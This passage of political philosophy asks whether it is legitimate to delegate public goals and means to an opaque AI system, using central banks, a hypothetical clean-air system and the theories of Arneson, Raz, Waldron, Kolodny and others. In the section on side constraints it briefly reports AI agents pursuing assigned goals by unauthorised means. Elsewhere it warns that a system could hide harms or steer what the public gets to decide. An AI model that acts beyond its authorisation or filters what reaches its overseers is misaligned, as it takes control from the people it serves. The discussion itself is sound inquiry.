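Independent central banks are probably the most familiar example of leaving the means to experts. The law sets a goal, usually stable prices, and a committee of officials sets interest rates to achieve it. On this picture, the inflation target is the end and the interest rate is the means. Central bankers often say they are independent in choosing their instruments but not their goals.

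The philosopher Jens van 't Klooster, in *The Ethics of Delegating Monetary Policy* (2020), argues that central banks choose goals as well as means. Most of their legal mandates are vague. Europe's governments told the European Central Bank to maintain price stability, and in 1998 the bank itself decided that this meant inflation below 2%. In 2003 it changed the target to below, but close to, 2%. The US Federal Reserve has to promote maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, but its mandate contains no guidance on what to do when these goals conflict.

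Even with a precise target, officials must decide how much economic harm to accept to meet it. After Britain voted to leave the European Union in 2016, the pound fell and the Bank of England expected inflation to exceed its target. It could have raised interest rates, but it chose to tolerate the inflation, arguing that raising them would increase unemployment by 250,000. Germany's Bundesbank made the opposite choice after reunification, and van ’t Klooster blames that choice for the deep recession that followed. He also cites an estimate that when the Federal Reserve raises its target rate by one percentage point, industrial production falls by 4.3% over two years. Prices begin to fall only after those two years. Whoever sets the rate is therefore deciding how many people should lose work for the sake of lower prices later.

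Defenders of independence reply that this leaves less to officials' values than it seems. Interest rates are a blunt tool with no clear pattern of winners and losers, so they are hard to use to favour particular groups. Stable prices help everyone plan, and a bank that ignores inflation will increase jobs only temporarily. Politicians also find it hard to keep a promise of low inflation, and businesses and workers push prices up by acting on that knowledge. A bank with a fixed mandate can make the promise believable. A clear goal also gives the public a standard for judging the bank.

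Paul Tucker (2020), a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, adds that an elected assembly sets the central bank's mandate and can rewrite or withdraw it. Pino (2025), in *Should Politicians Control the Money Supply?*, points out that every developed country has made monetary policy more independent over time. That suggests governments find this independence useful, but it doesn't show that central bankers avoid value judgements.

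Van ’t Klooster accepts part of this defence. He thinks that a ban on delegating political choices would itself restrict democracy, because voters may want their government to delegate. He asks the government to show that better policy makes up for its loss of control. He argues that the traditional justifications no longer held after the financial crisis of 2008, when central banks took on new goals and much more precise tools. By the end of 2018 the European Central Bank had spent 2.6 trillion euros on bonds issued mostly by governments but also by companies, including oil firms and the airline Ryanair. Such purchases raise the value of financial assets, which belong disproportionately to the richest households. Officials who want to take that into account have to present it as a matter of price stability, because that is their mandate. Diessner, in *The Politics of Monetary Union and the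 Democratic Legitimacy of the ECB*, goes further and holds that no democratic society can fully separate central banking from politics, even if the law requires it.

Interest rates are a blunt tool, which is a good reason to let central bankers set them. That reason doesn't apply to the clean-air system, which picks out individual factories and valleys. Its choices involve many more conflicts of value than a single interest rate does. And the Bank of England at least told the public that it was accepting higher inflation to protect jobs.

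### Adding limits and prices to the goal

The simplest fix is a side constraint. If voters or their representatives forbid the system from demolishing homes, it has to pick plan B. This restores democratic control over whatever the constraint covers, but it is crude, because the same ban would rule out a plan that saved 3,000 more lives and demolished one derelict farmhouse. People also have to think of the constraint in advance. A system that may not demolish homes could still make a village's houses useless by closing the only road to it. In 2026 AI companies reported several cases of agents pursuing assigned goals by unauthorised means, so people can't assume that a system will respect the constraints they do think of.

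A fuller objective gives each demolished home a weight, w, instead of banning demolition. Parliament might set w at 1/20, so that twenty homes count as much as one life saved each year. Plan A then scores 9,850 and loses to plan B by 50 points, while the plan with the derelict farmhouse wins easily. Van ’t Klooster suggests a similar reform for central banks, which would add goals to their mandates and an explanation of how to weigh them.

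Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments for the National Health Service, has long used a published cost threshold. When Badano wrote in 2019, the threshold was 20,000 to 30,000 pounds per quality-adjusted life year, a measure that combines how long people live with how healthy they are. NICE was very unlikely to reject a treatment that cost less than 20,000 pounds. But it still had to use judgement about more expensive treatments, which it could approve after considering other factors, even above 30,000 pounds in exceptional circumstances.

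Voters who set w in advance would be like a man who decides how much style matters before he has seen any suits. They would also need many more weights than one, because comparing twenty things people value takes at least nineteen exchange rates, and the rates may change with the amounts. Losing the 3,000th home in a region could be worse than losing the first, because by then a whole town has gone. A fuller objective restores democratic control only if citizens or their representatives, rather than engineers, choose the weights and can revise them after seeing the results.

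### Returning the conflict or predicting the answer

The system could instead return hard conflicts to the public. It would publish plans A and B with their expected effects, and parliament or the voters would choose. This restores more democratic control than the other repairs, because people decide the actual conflict knowing what they would give up under each plan, as Dewey would want. Van ’t Klooster proposes something similar for central banks, where elected governments would have more say when goals conflict.

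The drawback is delay. Plan A saves about 27 people a day, so if neither plan can start during a three-month consultation, roughly 2,500 people whom plan A would have saved will die. The government could reduce that number by starting immediately on whatever the two plans have in common.

Someone also has to decide which conflicts are hard enough to return to parliament. The public can't debate 400 measures a year, but if the system does the sorting, it controls what the public gets to decide. It might never flag the demolitions if its objective gives homes no weight. It would be safer for the law to send parliament every measure that displaces more than fifty households, along with the best alternative that displaces fewer. Officials could identify those measures without understanding the system's reasoning, but they would need independent experts or a rival system to look for alternatives,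 since the original system might overlook them.

The remaining repair is a system that infers what citizens would want. It might use surveys, past votes and house prices to predict that 58% of voters would prefer plan B, then carry out plan B without asking them. This avoids the delay, and if the predictions are good, people will usually get what they would have chosen. But it replaces democratic control with prediction. If citizens change their minds, they can't change the decision themselves and must rely on the system to detect the change. They may also never learn that a prediction was wrong, because there is no vote to reveal the mistake.

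Some designers might prefer to predict what citizens would want if they were fully informed. Dewey's own view of the good was close to this, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why he would not have accepted the shortcut. He thought information could never be complete, because circumstances keep changing and people keep imagining new ways to live. He also valued learning what to care about for its own sake, as well as for the answers it led to. A country that argued about the 3,000 homes might come to care more about treating its regions fairly. A system that skipped the argument could get the same plan built without citizens learning anything. It could also overrule what voters said on the grounds that they would think differently if they knew more, and if the system were opaque, they could not check that claim.

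The Spanish philosopher Daniel Innerarity argues in *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy* (2023) that machines are suited to well-defined problems, while the properly political part of politics involves decisions under ambiguity, where people have yet to settle what the problem is. Some citizens might see the demolitions as a loss the government can compensate, and others as an injustice to one region. They couldn't decide between these views by collecting more data on house prices.

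Innerarity's argument is risky as a prediction about what AI will never be able to do, but part of it would hold however capable the system became. If citizens haven't made up their minds about the demolitions, they have no settled preference for the system to discover. It could try to forecast what they would conclude after a debate, but their conclusion might depend on who spoke first or how someone worded the question. The system would then be choosing among several opinions the public could have reached.

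Prediction could still help the public decide. For example, a system could identify the measures people are likely to object to, so that those go to parliament first. But citizens keep control only if their vote overrides a wrong forecast. If the system predicts a majority for plan B and voters choose plan A, the government has to carry out plan A.

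## If good results make rule legitimate, does the public need to choose the ends?

An instrumentalist would question that last rule. Suppose plan B is better than plan A, but voters choose plan A and the government has to carry it out. Then 3,000 families lose their homes for a worse result. To an instrumentalist, citizens should have the final say only if giving it to them tends to produce better results. Letting voters choose the government's goals therefore has to be justified by its results, just as letting a machine choose the measures does.

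### Arneson's case against a basic right to a say

The American philosopher Richard Arneson begins *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy* (2003) by asking when it is legitimate for governments to force people to obey laws. He agrees, with some qualifications, that a legitimate government today has to be democratic. But he thinks democracy is legitimate, when it is, because over time it produces better consequences for people than any feasible alternative.

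The test is comparative, so a government can pass it with poor results. Arneson (2019), in *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*, recalls Churchill's joke that democracy is the worst system except for all the rest, and points out that someone could defend a dictatorship the same way. The dictatorship would only have to do slightly better than any other system the country could adopt, even if its people still lived miserably.

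A democracy can also start to fail the test without changing. If ministers choose clean-air measures badly, their rule is still legitimate until a better system becomes feasible. Arneson notes that "feasible" could cover anything people could set up if enough of them agreed, or only what they would support given their present beliefs. Rule by a machine may not be feasible in practice if citizens would refuse to obey it. Popular belief in a ruler, which is what Weber meant by legitimacy, therefore matters to an instrumentalist because it affects which systems would work.

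Arneson (2004), in *Democracy is not intrinsically just*, rejects the common view that people have a right to vote regardless of the results. He quotes a character in a Bertolt Brecht play who declares that things belong to the people who are good for them, and he accepts this principle for political power. He thinks it is wrong to give nobles power because of their birth, and equally wrong to hold that everyone is born with a right to an equal share of it.

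A teaching handout, *An argument against a basic right to democratic say*, sets out Arneson's argument. A basic right to a say would be one that people have whether or not the law recognises it and whether or not it is useful. An equal say means that two people with the same talents and the same willingness to put effort into politics have the same chance of influencing the result. Arneson's main premise is that any right that gives someone significant power over other people's lives needs an instrumental justification. A right to an equal say gives people such power, so it needs an instrumental justification and therefore isn't basic.

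Most of the dispute is about the main premise. It is plausible for driving licences, since nobody thinks a bad driver has a right to drive regardless of the harm he causes. Voting also involves power over others, because the electorate as a whole can close a factory or send people to jail, and each voter has a small share in that power. A critic might answer that one vote among millions gives nobody significant power over anyone, but a small share is still power over others.

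A more serious objection is that a community of equals is valuable in itself. On the handout's simplified reading, Arneson replies that people aren't equal in the relevant ways, because they differ greatly in political skill and in how hard they work at understanding justice. This won't convince someone who thinks political equality rests on equal moral standing rather than skill.

The philosopher Steven Wall shares Arneson's egalitarian standard. As Fabienne Peter explains in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, both value political equality only for its contribution to good outcomes. On their view, a country with unequal votes could be more legitimate than one with equal votes if its gap between rich and poor were much narrower. Jason Brennan similarly argues in *Against Democracy* that the vote isn't good in itself, and that people shouldn't treat an unequal vote as an insult if it leads to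 better government. He discusses systems that would give extra votes to people who pass an exam, or deny the vote to people who fail one.

### What the mountain example supports

Arneson imagines five strangers stranded high on a mountain who must rope themselves together to get down. Three are experienced mountaineers and two novices. The novices want an equal vote because every decision affects all five equally. The mountaineers refuse and, being stronger, force the novices to follow them. Arneson sides with the mountaineers. He thinks nobody has a right to take part in a decision if doing so makes it worse and causes others serious, avoidable harm. He would say the same if a mistake meant only broken bones or an extra night in the cold, or if the mountain were so tall that the five spent their whole lives descending it.

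But all five want to get down safely, so the example only supports letting the mountaineers choose the means. Suppose the novices wanted to spend two more days searching for a missing friend, and the mountaineers wanted to go straight down. The mountaineers could use their knowledge of ropes and snow to estimate the danger of staying, but not to determine how much danger was worth accepting to find the friend.

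In another of Arneson's examples, a boat full of refugees sinks near a beach, and only a few of the sunbathers have the lifeguard training to organise a rescue. The others have a duty to help, which they can fulfil only by obeying the lifeguards. Morality made rescue the goal without a vote. An instrumentalist can likewise hold that impartial moral principles determine which political ends are right, and that voters or machines may be better or worse at identifying them.

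Arneson agrees with Estlund that knowing better gives nobody a right to rule, but his reason is that anyone, expert or not, has a claim to power only if their having it improves results. Experts might make better laws and still make life worse, for example because people who can't vote stop caring about the common good.

### How good does a machine have to be?

Suppose that a public decision turns out well only if the end is right and the means are right for that end. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the chance of a good result:

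P(good result) = P(right end) × P(right means, given the right end)

In a hypothetical case, the public picks the right end with probability 0.8, because people know a good deal about what matters to them, but the right means with probability only 0.5, because policy is hard. A machine picks the right means with probability 0.95. If it also picked the end, it would pick the right one with probability q.

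| Who chooses the end | Who chooses the means | Chance of a good result |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Public | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 |
| Public | Machine | 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 |
| Machine | Machine | 0.95q |

Handing over the choice of means nearly doubles the chance of a good result. An instrumentalist doesn't mind that nobody can follow the machine's reasoning, since understanding it would not by itself change these numbers. If q is more than 0.8, then 0.95q is more than 0.76, and the public should give up the choice of ends as well.

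So on this account, legitimacy doesn't require democratic control of ends. Such control isn't sufficient either, since a country could vote on its ends and hand the means to officials who do much worse than the best available alternative. Voters can also choose a terrible end. Arneson imagines a society much like mid-twentieth-century Northern Ireland, where every Catholic has a vote but a stable Protestant majority uses fair elections to pass laws that subordinate Catholics.

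The calculation treats all failures as equally bad, but reaching a wrong end can be worse than reaching none. Suppose that reaching the right end is worth 1, reaching a wrong end does harm worth h, and failing to reach any end is worth 0. When the public chooses both ends and means, the expected value is 0.40 − 0.10h. When the machine chooses the means, it is 0.76 − 0.19h. The machine is an improvement only if h is less than 4. If wrong ends do more harm than that, society is safer with the public's less effective means, because the machine also makes wrong ends more likely to be reached.

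### From better means to better ends

According to one argument, a machine could become better than the public at choosing ends because skill at finding means supplies much of the knowledge needed to judge ends. Dewey's walker, for example, found out whether the lake was worth reaching by working out how to get there. Similarly, voters rank clean air against jobs without knowing how many jobs are at stake, while a system that has compared hundreds of plans has good estimates.

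Many ends are also means to something else. People want clean air mostly because they want long and healthy lives. If a machine is better than people at choosing means, then perhaps it should decide whether to spend the 40 billion dollars on clean air, safer roads or a malaria vaccine. The same argument applies to longer lives if people want those for the sake of something else. Repeating the argument would leave people to choose only the ends they value for their own sake.

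As the means improve, the public's mistakes about ends also make up a larger share of the failures. When the public chooses both ends and means, 60% of decisions fail, and a wrong end accounts for a third of those failures. If the machine chooses the means instead, only 24% of decisions fail, but a wrong end accounts for five-sixths of those failures. A government trying to reduce the remaining failures would soon question the public's vote on ends.

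These arguments show how q could rise, but not that it would exceed 0.8. Danaher, following Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, notes that a group can have superior knowledge for only a limited set of decisions. Arneson makes the related point that an exam for voters could identify people who know a lot about public affairs and reason well about means, but these people could use their skill for bad ends as easily as good ones. The clean-air system could predict exactly how many homes plan A would destroy and still give each home the wrong weight.

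Why the public gets ends wrong also matters. Suppose that three-quarters of its mistakes come from ignorance of what an end would cost, and the rest from bad values. A machine that knew the costs and shared the public's values would be right 95% of the time. But the government could get the same benefit by publishing the machine's estimates before the vote. If everyone read and understood them, the public would also be right 95% of the time, and the chance of a good result would be about 0.90. Brennan would doubt that voters would read them, and he would probably be right about many. Still, the machine's better knowledge of costs is a reason to take the choice of ends away from voters only to the extent that they can't or won't use that knowledge themselves.

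### Does cruelty count as a result?

Danaher's example of the mistreated witnesses is an objection to pure instrumentalism. Danaher anticipates the instrumentalist's reply that the witnesses' suffering is also a result.

Suppose courts could convict five more guilty people a year by torturing forty witnesses. Once the torture counts among the results, the method is clearly worse than ordinary questioning. This reply handles most realistic cases, because cruelty usually does great harm and gains little. But it still allows a big enough gain to outweigh cruelty, much as the weight w allowed a big enough gain to outweigh demolished homes. If torturing one witness prevented a thousand murders, an instrumentalist who simply added up the harms would have to approve.

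Arneson's test could give great weight to violations of people's rights instead of just adding up harms, because it uses impartial moral principles without requiring that they measure only pleasure or well-being. He also allows that moral side constraints may limit how people bring a regime about. If someone extended those constraints to the regime's later actions, torture would be wrong even when it produced good results. But then good results would no longer be enough to justify a procedure, and the view would be close to the mixed account Danaher prefers.

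For the clean-air system, the reply works only if someone counts the suffering the system causes. A stove ban could leave old people freezing in their homes, and the measured results would still look excellent if the objective included only deaths from pollution.

### Raz's service conception

The philosopher Joseph Raz also judges rulers by what they do for the people they rule. Unlike Arneson, he asks in *The Problem of Authority* (2006) what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's, so his account is more about authority than about the right to use force. He calls it the service conception, because on this view authorities exist to help people act on reasons they already have.

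*Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) sets out the normal justification thesis, the central test in Raz's account of authority. Under this thesis, someone normally has authority over you if you are likely to comply better with the reasons that already apply to you by accepting their directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly.

A woman in one of the valleys where the system has banned wood stoves already has a strong reason not to poison her neighbours. She can't determine whether smoke from her stove drifts out to sea or settles over the village, but the system can. Obeying the ban therefore makes her more likely to do what she already had reason to do. Whether she voted for cleaner air makes no difference, because the danger to her neighbours' lungs gave her that reason before the referendum.

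Raz thinks that an authority should act mainly on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. Its directive then replaces those reasons rather than being weighed against them, much as a court's verdict settles a case for the parties. So the woman shouldn't ignore a ban because her stove is small, since the system was supposed to have taken that into account. If she reconsiders every ban, she is again relying on her own judgement, which the system was meant to improve on.

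Raz adds an independence condition, which holds that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. A matchmaking service might choose better spouses than people choose for themselves, but most people would still deny that it could have authority over whom they marry. How to heat a house is a less personal choice, though someone whose family has cooked on the same stove for generations might disagree.

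If a country's ends are something people should decide for themselves, voters would keep that choice even if q were 0.99. But Raz's condition is about one person making her own decision, and a voter may be outvoted. A referendum gives each citizen one vote among millions on how everybody has to live, which is very different from choosing a husband. Someone could argue that deciding together has the same value as deciding for yourself, but that would defend the vote on grounds other than its results. Raz admits that the value of deciding for yourself and the value of deciding well may not be comparable, and that it is then undetermined whether you are subject to the authority.

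Raz's account seems to give authority to any ruler who is expert enough. Scott Hershovitz objected that it can't deny legitimacy to rational, expert dictators. *The Limits of Razian Authority* treats this as a stronger criticism than the claim that Raz sets no limits on what an authority may command. Part of Raz's answer could be a further condition, that an authority's subjects must be able to know it passes the other tests. A dictator who hid his failures would then have no authority, even if he ruled well.

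### Can anyone know that an opaque system passes?

Raz requires this knowledge because people who obey without reliable grounds will obey good and bad authorities alike. He expects only a reasonable inquiry, which should be more thorough when more is at stake. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) reads him as requiring that subjects can still evaluate the authority's performance independently, and warns that a vast gap in ability between people and a machine threatens this.

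Opacity threatens such knowledge but doesn't make it impossible. People need reliable grounds for thinking that the system helps them, but they don't need to know its reasoning. Patients take drugs on this basis. Seth Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), considers the argument that people would choose a treatment that doctors can't explain if it has proved to work better than one they can. He doesn't think the example generalises widely. Doctors and patients in a well-functioning health system have aligned interests. Randomised trials can also show that a treatment works when nobody knows why, but they aren't available for every use of power.

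The clean-air country could run a trial, assigning forty valleys by lot to the system's measures and forty to measures chosen by human experts, and compare deaths after three years. The woman with the stove would learn whether the system was generally better at reducing deaths, but not whether it was right about her stove or whether the ban served her other reasons, such as keeping a sick father warm. The trial also couldn't test whether reducing deaths was the right end, because the researchers would have to choose which outcome to measure before they began.

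Placani raises the same problem for Raz's theory as a whole. To test whether an authority helps them act on the right reasons, people need some idea of what those reasons are, which Raz never fully explains. People with different values and traditions will disagree about the reasons, and therefore about whether an authority passes the test. Placani also argues that passing the test gives people a reason to act *as if* an authority were legitimate, but not a reason to believe that it is. This objection is less convincing, because on Raz's account passing the test is most of what it means to be legitimate.

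### Reasons to keep the vote

Even if voting is only a means to good results, it may be an effective one. Citizens know things about their own lives that rulers don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the argument that democracy takes more people's interests into account than monarchy or aristocracy because it gives everyone some power. In the best-known version of this argument, the economist Amartya Sen claims that no democracy with a relatively free press has had a substantial famine, because politicians who face elections and press scrutiny have an incentive to respond to the poor.

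The argument that rulers need votes to learn what citizens need weakens as the system improves. A machine that could interview every citizen and read the hospital records might learn more about their needs than a ballot could convey. Citizens would still supply the information, but they wouldn't have to vote to do it. The argument about incentives would hold for longer, because the ministers who own the machine would have their own interests even if the machine had none.

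Voting also lets people correct mistakes. Crooked Timber's *Democratic legitimacy and democracy's priority* (2013) discusses a defence of democracy by Jack Knight and James Johnson that appeals to knowledge spread among many people and to institutions that keep testing competing ideas. If the public starts with a 0.8 chance of having the right end, and each later election halves the remaining chance of error, its chance of being right rises to 0.9 in the second term and 0.95 in the third, and averages about 0.92 over five terms. If nobody could revise the machine's choice of end, q would have to exceed 0.92, not 0.8, for the machine to do better.

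A more capable system makes fewer mistakes about means, which leaves voters less to correct. But if it measures its progress by the wrong end, it won't detect that mistake. Voters don't always correct such mistakes either. Arneson's Protestant majority could win every election for fifty years and never regret its choice. The public may also be able to correct mistakes without choosing the ends, since a vote every few years on whether to keep the system might be enough.

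Arneson mentions benefits of voting that don't depend on the quality of the laws. Having a vote might make people more public-spirited and more willing to cooperate, as John Stuart Mill thought. Brennan replies that studies of actual democracies haven't confirmed this. Arneson thinks the relevant question is how the same society would have fared without democracy, which is much harder to study. If these benefits exist, they are still a reason to let people vote when a machine would make better decisions, but they have to outweigh the harm from the worse decisions that voting produces.

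Doubt about who may define a good result is the reason that weakens least. In the calculation, q was the probability of choosing the right end, but nobody knows how to measure it. Arneson says that we have no idea how to construct a neutral test of moral competence. The clean-air system's twenty-eight successes in thirty programmes are good evidence about its choice of means, but somebody else had already chosen the end each time, so they are no evidence about q.

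Misjudging q could also do great harm. If the public's wrong ends do as much harm as right ends do good, and the machine's wrong ends do ten times as much harm, q has to exceed about 0.96 before the machine should choose the ends. The machine's mistakes might well be worse, because voters can reverse their own bad choices at the next election. Making the machine better at choosing means doesn't lower this threshold.

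If there is no test for which rulers are good at identifying justice, Arneson suggests, people could give power to a party committed to the theory of justice with the best arguments behind it. He calls this the Bolshevik strategy and admits that its record is horrible, though he thinks a one-party state could in principle be liberal. The equivalent for a machine would be to write a theory of justice into its objective. Arneson thinks people can adopt such a strategy while accepting that any moral theory held today is very likely to be partly wrong. In that case, somebody has to be able to rewrite the objective, and if voters can do this most reliably, an instrumentalist has a reason to leave the choice of ends with them.

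## If fair procedure makes rule legitimate, is a vote on the ends enough?

Proceduralists have a simpler reason to leave the choice of ends to voters. They think voters have a right to choose, whether or not they choose well. If the country picks plan A in a fair vote, plan A is legitimate even if plan B would have been better. Few philosophers hold this view without limits. Christiano, for example, denies that a majority may strip other citizens of the vote, however fair the ballot. Proceduralists also disagree about what makes a procedure fair, so they disagree about whether a referendum on clean air could make a machine's decision to close a cement works legitimate.

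### Equal votes and the decision to delegate

In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that politics arises because people need a common decision but disagree about what it should be. They also disagree about justice, so they can't settle the matter by checking who is right. Waldron defends majority voting because it gives each person's view the most weight it can have while everyone's view counts equally. The losers only have to accept that the country needed one decision and that their view counted as much as anybody's, even if they still think the majority was wrong.

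Waldron's argument seems to apply to the decision to use the system as well as to the target. Citizens disagree about who should choose clean-air measures, just as they disagree about how much to spend. Suppose they elect a parliament by an equal vote, and parliament lets the system choose. Someone who wanted ministers to choose has lost fairly, like someone who thought 40 billion dollars was too much. On this reasoning, the stove ban could be legitimate even though nobody voted on it.

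But Waldron's case against letting courts strike down laws also gives a reason for caution. Defenders of this power sometimes reply that the people voted for it. Waldron answers that if people voted for a dictatorship, democratic principles might be a reason to let them have it, but the dictatorship still wouldn't be democratic. Similarly, a fair vote may entitle the country to try the system without making the system's later decisions the voters' own.

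Estlund finds a deeper problem in Waldron's position. Waldron wants political power to be justifiable to each person who lives under it, and he thinks reasonable people disagree about almost everything. If so, some of them will reasonably object even to majority rule. Estlund concludes that Waldron must give up part of his position, unless "justifiable" means something weaker than "beyond reasonable objection". The owner of the cement works might think that no majority may put her livelihood under a machine's control, and outvoting her doesn't answer that objection.

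Christiano's proceduralism gives the owner a fuller answer. He thinks institutions must treat citizens as equals in a way citizens can see. People tend to favour their own interests and misunderstand other people's, so anyone with less than an equal say has good reason to suspect that their interests count for less. In *Epistocratic Paternalism*, Estlund (2019) reads Christiano as valuing equal power over decisions because it is a public acknowledgement that everyone's interests matter equally. The owner received that acknowledgement when she voted on the country's target, and Christiano allows citizens to leave most decisions about means to others.

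Opacity makes this kind of equality harder to see. Suppose the system closes factories in the north for five years running. Northerners can't tell whether the north has the dirtiest air or whether the system gives their losses less weight. The government could help by publishing the lives saved and jobs lost in each region, even without revealing how the system works. If the figures showed that one region always bore the losses while others always gained, Christiano would have grounds to object, because he thinks a democracy's authority weakens when the same minority loses every time.

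The vote to delegate also becomes less convincing over time. If half a million people turn eighteen every year, by the end of a ten-year programme five million adults will have lived under it without voting on it. Repeating the vote every few years would fix this, provided that citizens could really reverse the decision. If the ministry has dismissed its air-quality staff and the system's maker owns all the data, a vote to end the arrangement would leave the country with no way to choose measures. An equal vote to delegate is therefore most convincing when the country can repeat it and has kept an alternative to go back to.

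Ordinary elections raise a milder form of the same problem. *What Role Can Equality Play in the Justification of Representative Democracy?* (2018) argues that equality is a good reason to prefer elected representatives to an oligarchy or a hereditary king, but is hard to reconcile with the wide discretion representatives have between elections. If this is right, the clean-air system is more worrying, because voters can at least question a minister during her term. But someone who thinks regular elections make such discretion acceptable could also accept it in a machine, as long as the machine's mandate came up for renewal too.

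### Would a coin toss be just as fair?

Estlund objects to Richardson that random choice would do just as well if only fairness mattered. This is also his best-known objection to pure proceduralism. Tossing a coin to decide whether to ban wood stoves would give neither side an advantage and leave no room for bribery, yet almost everyone would think it mad to govern a country this way. Estlund infers that people who prefer voting are relying on something besides fairness, and he thinks this is the tendency of votes to produce better decisions than chance.

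Proceduralists can reply that the result of a coin toss doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. In a town with 101 voters and two options, a coin toss gives no voter any chance of deciding the result. Drawing one ballot at random gives each voter a 1 in 101 chance, or about 1%. Under majority rule, a voter decides the result whenever the other hundred split evenly, which happens about 8% of the time if each of them is equally likely to vote either way. Voters have equal influence under all three procedures, but they have the most under majority rule.

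The mathematician Kenneth May proved a related result in 1952. For a choice between two options, majority rule is the only rule that always gives an outcome (possibly a tie), treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets one voter break a tie by changing her mind. A coin toss also treats voters and options alike, but its outcome doesn't depend on anyone's vote.

Estlund could ask why decisions should respond to people's opinions if those opinions are no better than chance. A proceduralist can say that responding to them shows respect for people who have a view about the rules they will live under, however good or bad that view is. That is a decent answer to the coin-toss objection, but it counts against the clean-air system, because a householder's opinion about stoves has no more effect on the system's choice than it would have on a coin toss. The system surely decides better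 than a coin would, but a proceduralist who defended it on that ground would be arguing from results.

People sometimes agree in advance to let chance decide. Some election laws settle a tie by drawing lots, and few people dispute the winner's right to take office. So a fair procedure can hand a decision to another procedure that doesn't respond to people's opinions. But a tied election is a special case because the voters have already had their say on the candidates and favoured neither, whereas they have had no say on which cement works should close.

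### Can a machine be anybody's superior?

Another kind of proceduralist, less troubled by the coin, thinks the point of an equal vote is to prevent some people from ranking above others. In *Rule Over None II*, Niko Kolodny (2014) bases the case for democracy on social equality. He denies that the case is that democracy gives people what they want, makes them self-governing or offers them worthwhile civic activity. In his later book *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny (2023) argues that people have claims against inferiority, meaning claims not to stand below another person in a hierarchy. A dictator who governs well still stands above his subjects, so good government doesn't remove their complaint.

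Viehoff, in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* (2014), uses a similar idea to explain why people should obey laws they think are wrong. He first rejects the simpler explanation that anyone who disobeys a democratic law puts her own judgement above everyone else's. Suppose a woman keeps burning wood because she thinks the stove ban is unjust. Her reason is the ban's injustice, and her judgement is only her attempt to determine whether it is unjust. If she turned out to be mistaken, she would admit that she'd had no such reason. So she isn't claiming more authority for her own opinion than for her neighbours'.

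Viehoff bases his own explanation on relationships between equals, such as friendship. These relationships are valuable partly because neither side uses superior power to get its way. Friends who disagree about where to eat can toss a coin and stick to the result, which avoids a contest over who is stronger. Obeying an equal vote has the same value among citizens. According to Viehoff, the vote has authority because nobody has more say than anyone else. This doesn't require each person to have any say, so he accepts that drawing lots can also preserve equality.

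If nobody owned or had designed the clean-air system, and nobody could influence it, no citizen would have any say over the stoves, so none would have more than another. On Viehoff's account, such a machine might be about as acceptable as a coin toss. Kolodny's claims hold between natural persons, and Pettit (2026) reports in *Domination and Subordination* that Kolodny connects his ideal with "having no other individual as master". People who live under an ownerless machine may have plenty to complain about, but on Kolodny's account they aren't anybody's inferiors.

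Under Pettit's own theory, though, the ownerless machine could dominate people without being their social superior. He holds that someone dominates you if they have a power to interfere in your choices that you don't control, and in the definition that Estlund quotes, the one with the power may be an "agent or agency". A machine that issues orders and has inspectors fine people who ignore them is arguably an agency, even if it isn't a person. Whether the difference between domination and inferiority is real or only a matter of definitions depends on why inferiority is bad. If it is bad because other people look down on you, a machine that has no attitudes can't cause that harm, but if it is bad because you have to do as you are told, a machine can cause it as well as a human ruler can.

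In practice, systems have owners and designers, who are much easier to see as superiors. Estlund distinguishes power over a decision from power over people. A town that votes on a street's name exercises only the first, because the name doesn't force anyone to do anything, while a town that sets a speed limit exercises both. He adds that rule can be unequal in two separate ways, since some people may have more power over the laws than others or may be less subject to them. Officials from a colonising country can have both advantages.

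Suppose a foreign company built the clean-air system. Its engineers left homes out of the objective, and as a result 3,000 families could lose their houses. The families have no comparable power over the engineers, who live abroad, where the system doesn't restrict what they burn. Giving each engineer one vote in the referendum wouldn't make them the families' equals, because they would still be making rules that bind other people and not themselves.

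Opacity limits the engineers' power over any particular owner, because they can't predict which cement works the system will close. But Estlund points out that being subject to someone depends on what they could do, even if they never do it. If the engineers could build in a preference for their own customers' factories, people are already subject to them, and the system's opacity makes such a preference hard for outsiders to find.

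For a social egalitarian, a vote on the ends could be enough if it came with strict controls on the people who run the system. An elected body would need authority over the objective and would have to approve every change to it, and the designers would have to obey the same laws as everyone else. Viehoff adds that democratic authority has further limits, including justice and a requirement that citizens show concern for one another. A majority that let the system flatten a region for a trivial gain would probably exceed those limits.

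Estlund thinks every view of this sort faces the same challenge, which is how much good government people should give up for the sake of equality. Most people accept that parents may overrule young children and that children may not vote. This suggests that a large enough gap in competence can override a claim to equality, and the gap between a superintelligence and the public would be enormous. Estlund doesn't say that the challenge succeeds. He notes that the size of the gap is probably not the only thing that matters with children, since nobody may take over a reasonably competent adult's life just because they would run it better. By that standard, the existence of a more competent machine wouldn't put competent voters in the position of children. But a vote also affects other people, so the claim to cast it is weaker than the claim to run one's own life.

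### Reasons that citizens can understand

Deliberative democrats think legitimacy requires public reasoning as well as equal power. In an early essay, Habermas favoured a continuing exchange between experts and the public. He later argued that a law is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a rational discussion. Joshua Cohen similarly holds that outcomes are legitimate if and only if equals could reach a free and reasoned agreement on them. On these views, a vote matters mainly as the conclusion of a discussion in which people gave each other reasons.

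Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson argue in *What Deliberative Democracy Means* that the reasons for a decision must be ones that people who want fair terms of cooperation can accept and that the citizens who hear them can understand. The decision binds everybody for a time, but it has to stay open to challenge. Gutmann and Thompson's example is the American decision to invade Iraq in 2003. "Because the majority favors the war" would not have been a good enough reason for it, since that only describes a procedure. If the owner of the cement works asks why it had to close, the answer "because you all voted to let the system decide" fails for the same reason.

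A possible way round this comes from Gutmann and Thompson, who allow decisions without deliberation, including bargaining and even secret operations, as long as somebody justifies those methods through deliberation at some point. A government could hold a long public debate on whether to use the clean-air system, present the system's record, answer critics and then let it run without interference. Each measure would then rest on a reason everyone could understand, which is that the system usually saves more lives than the alternatives.

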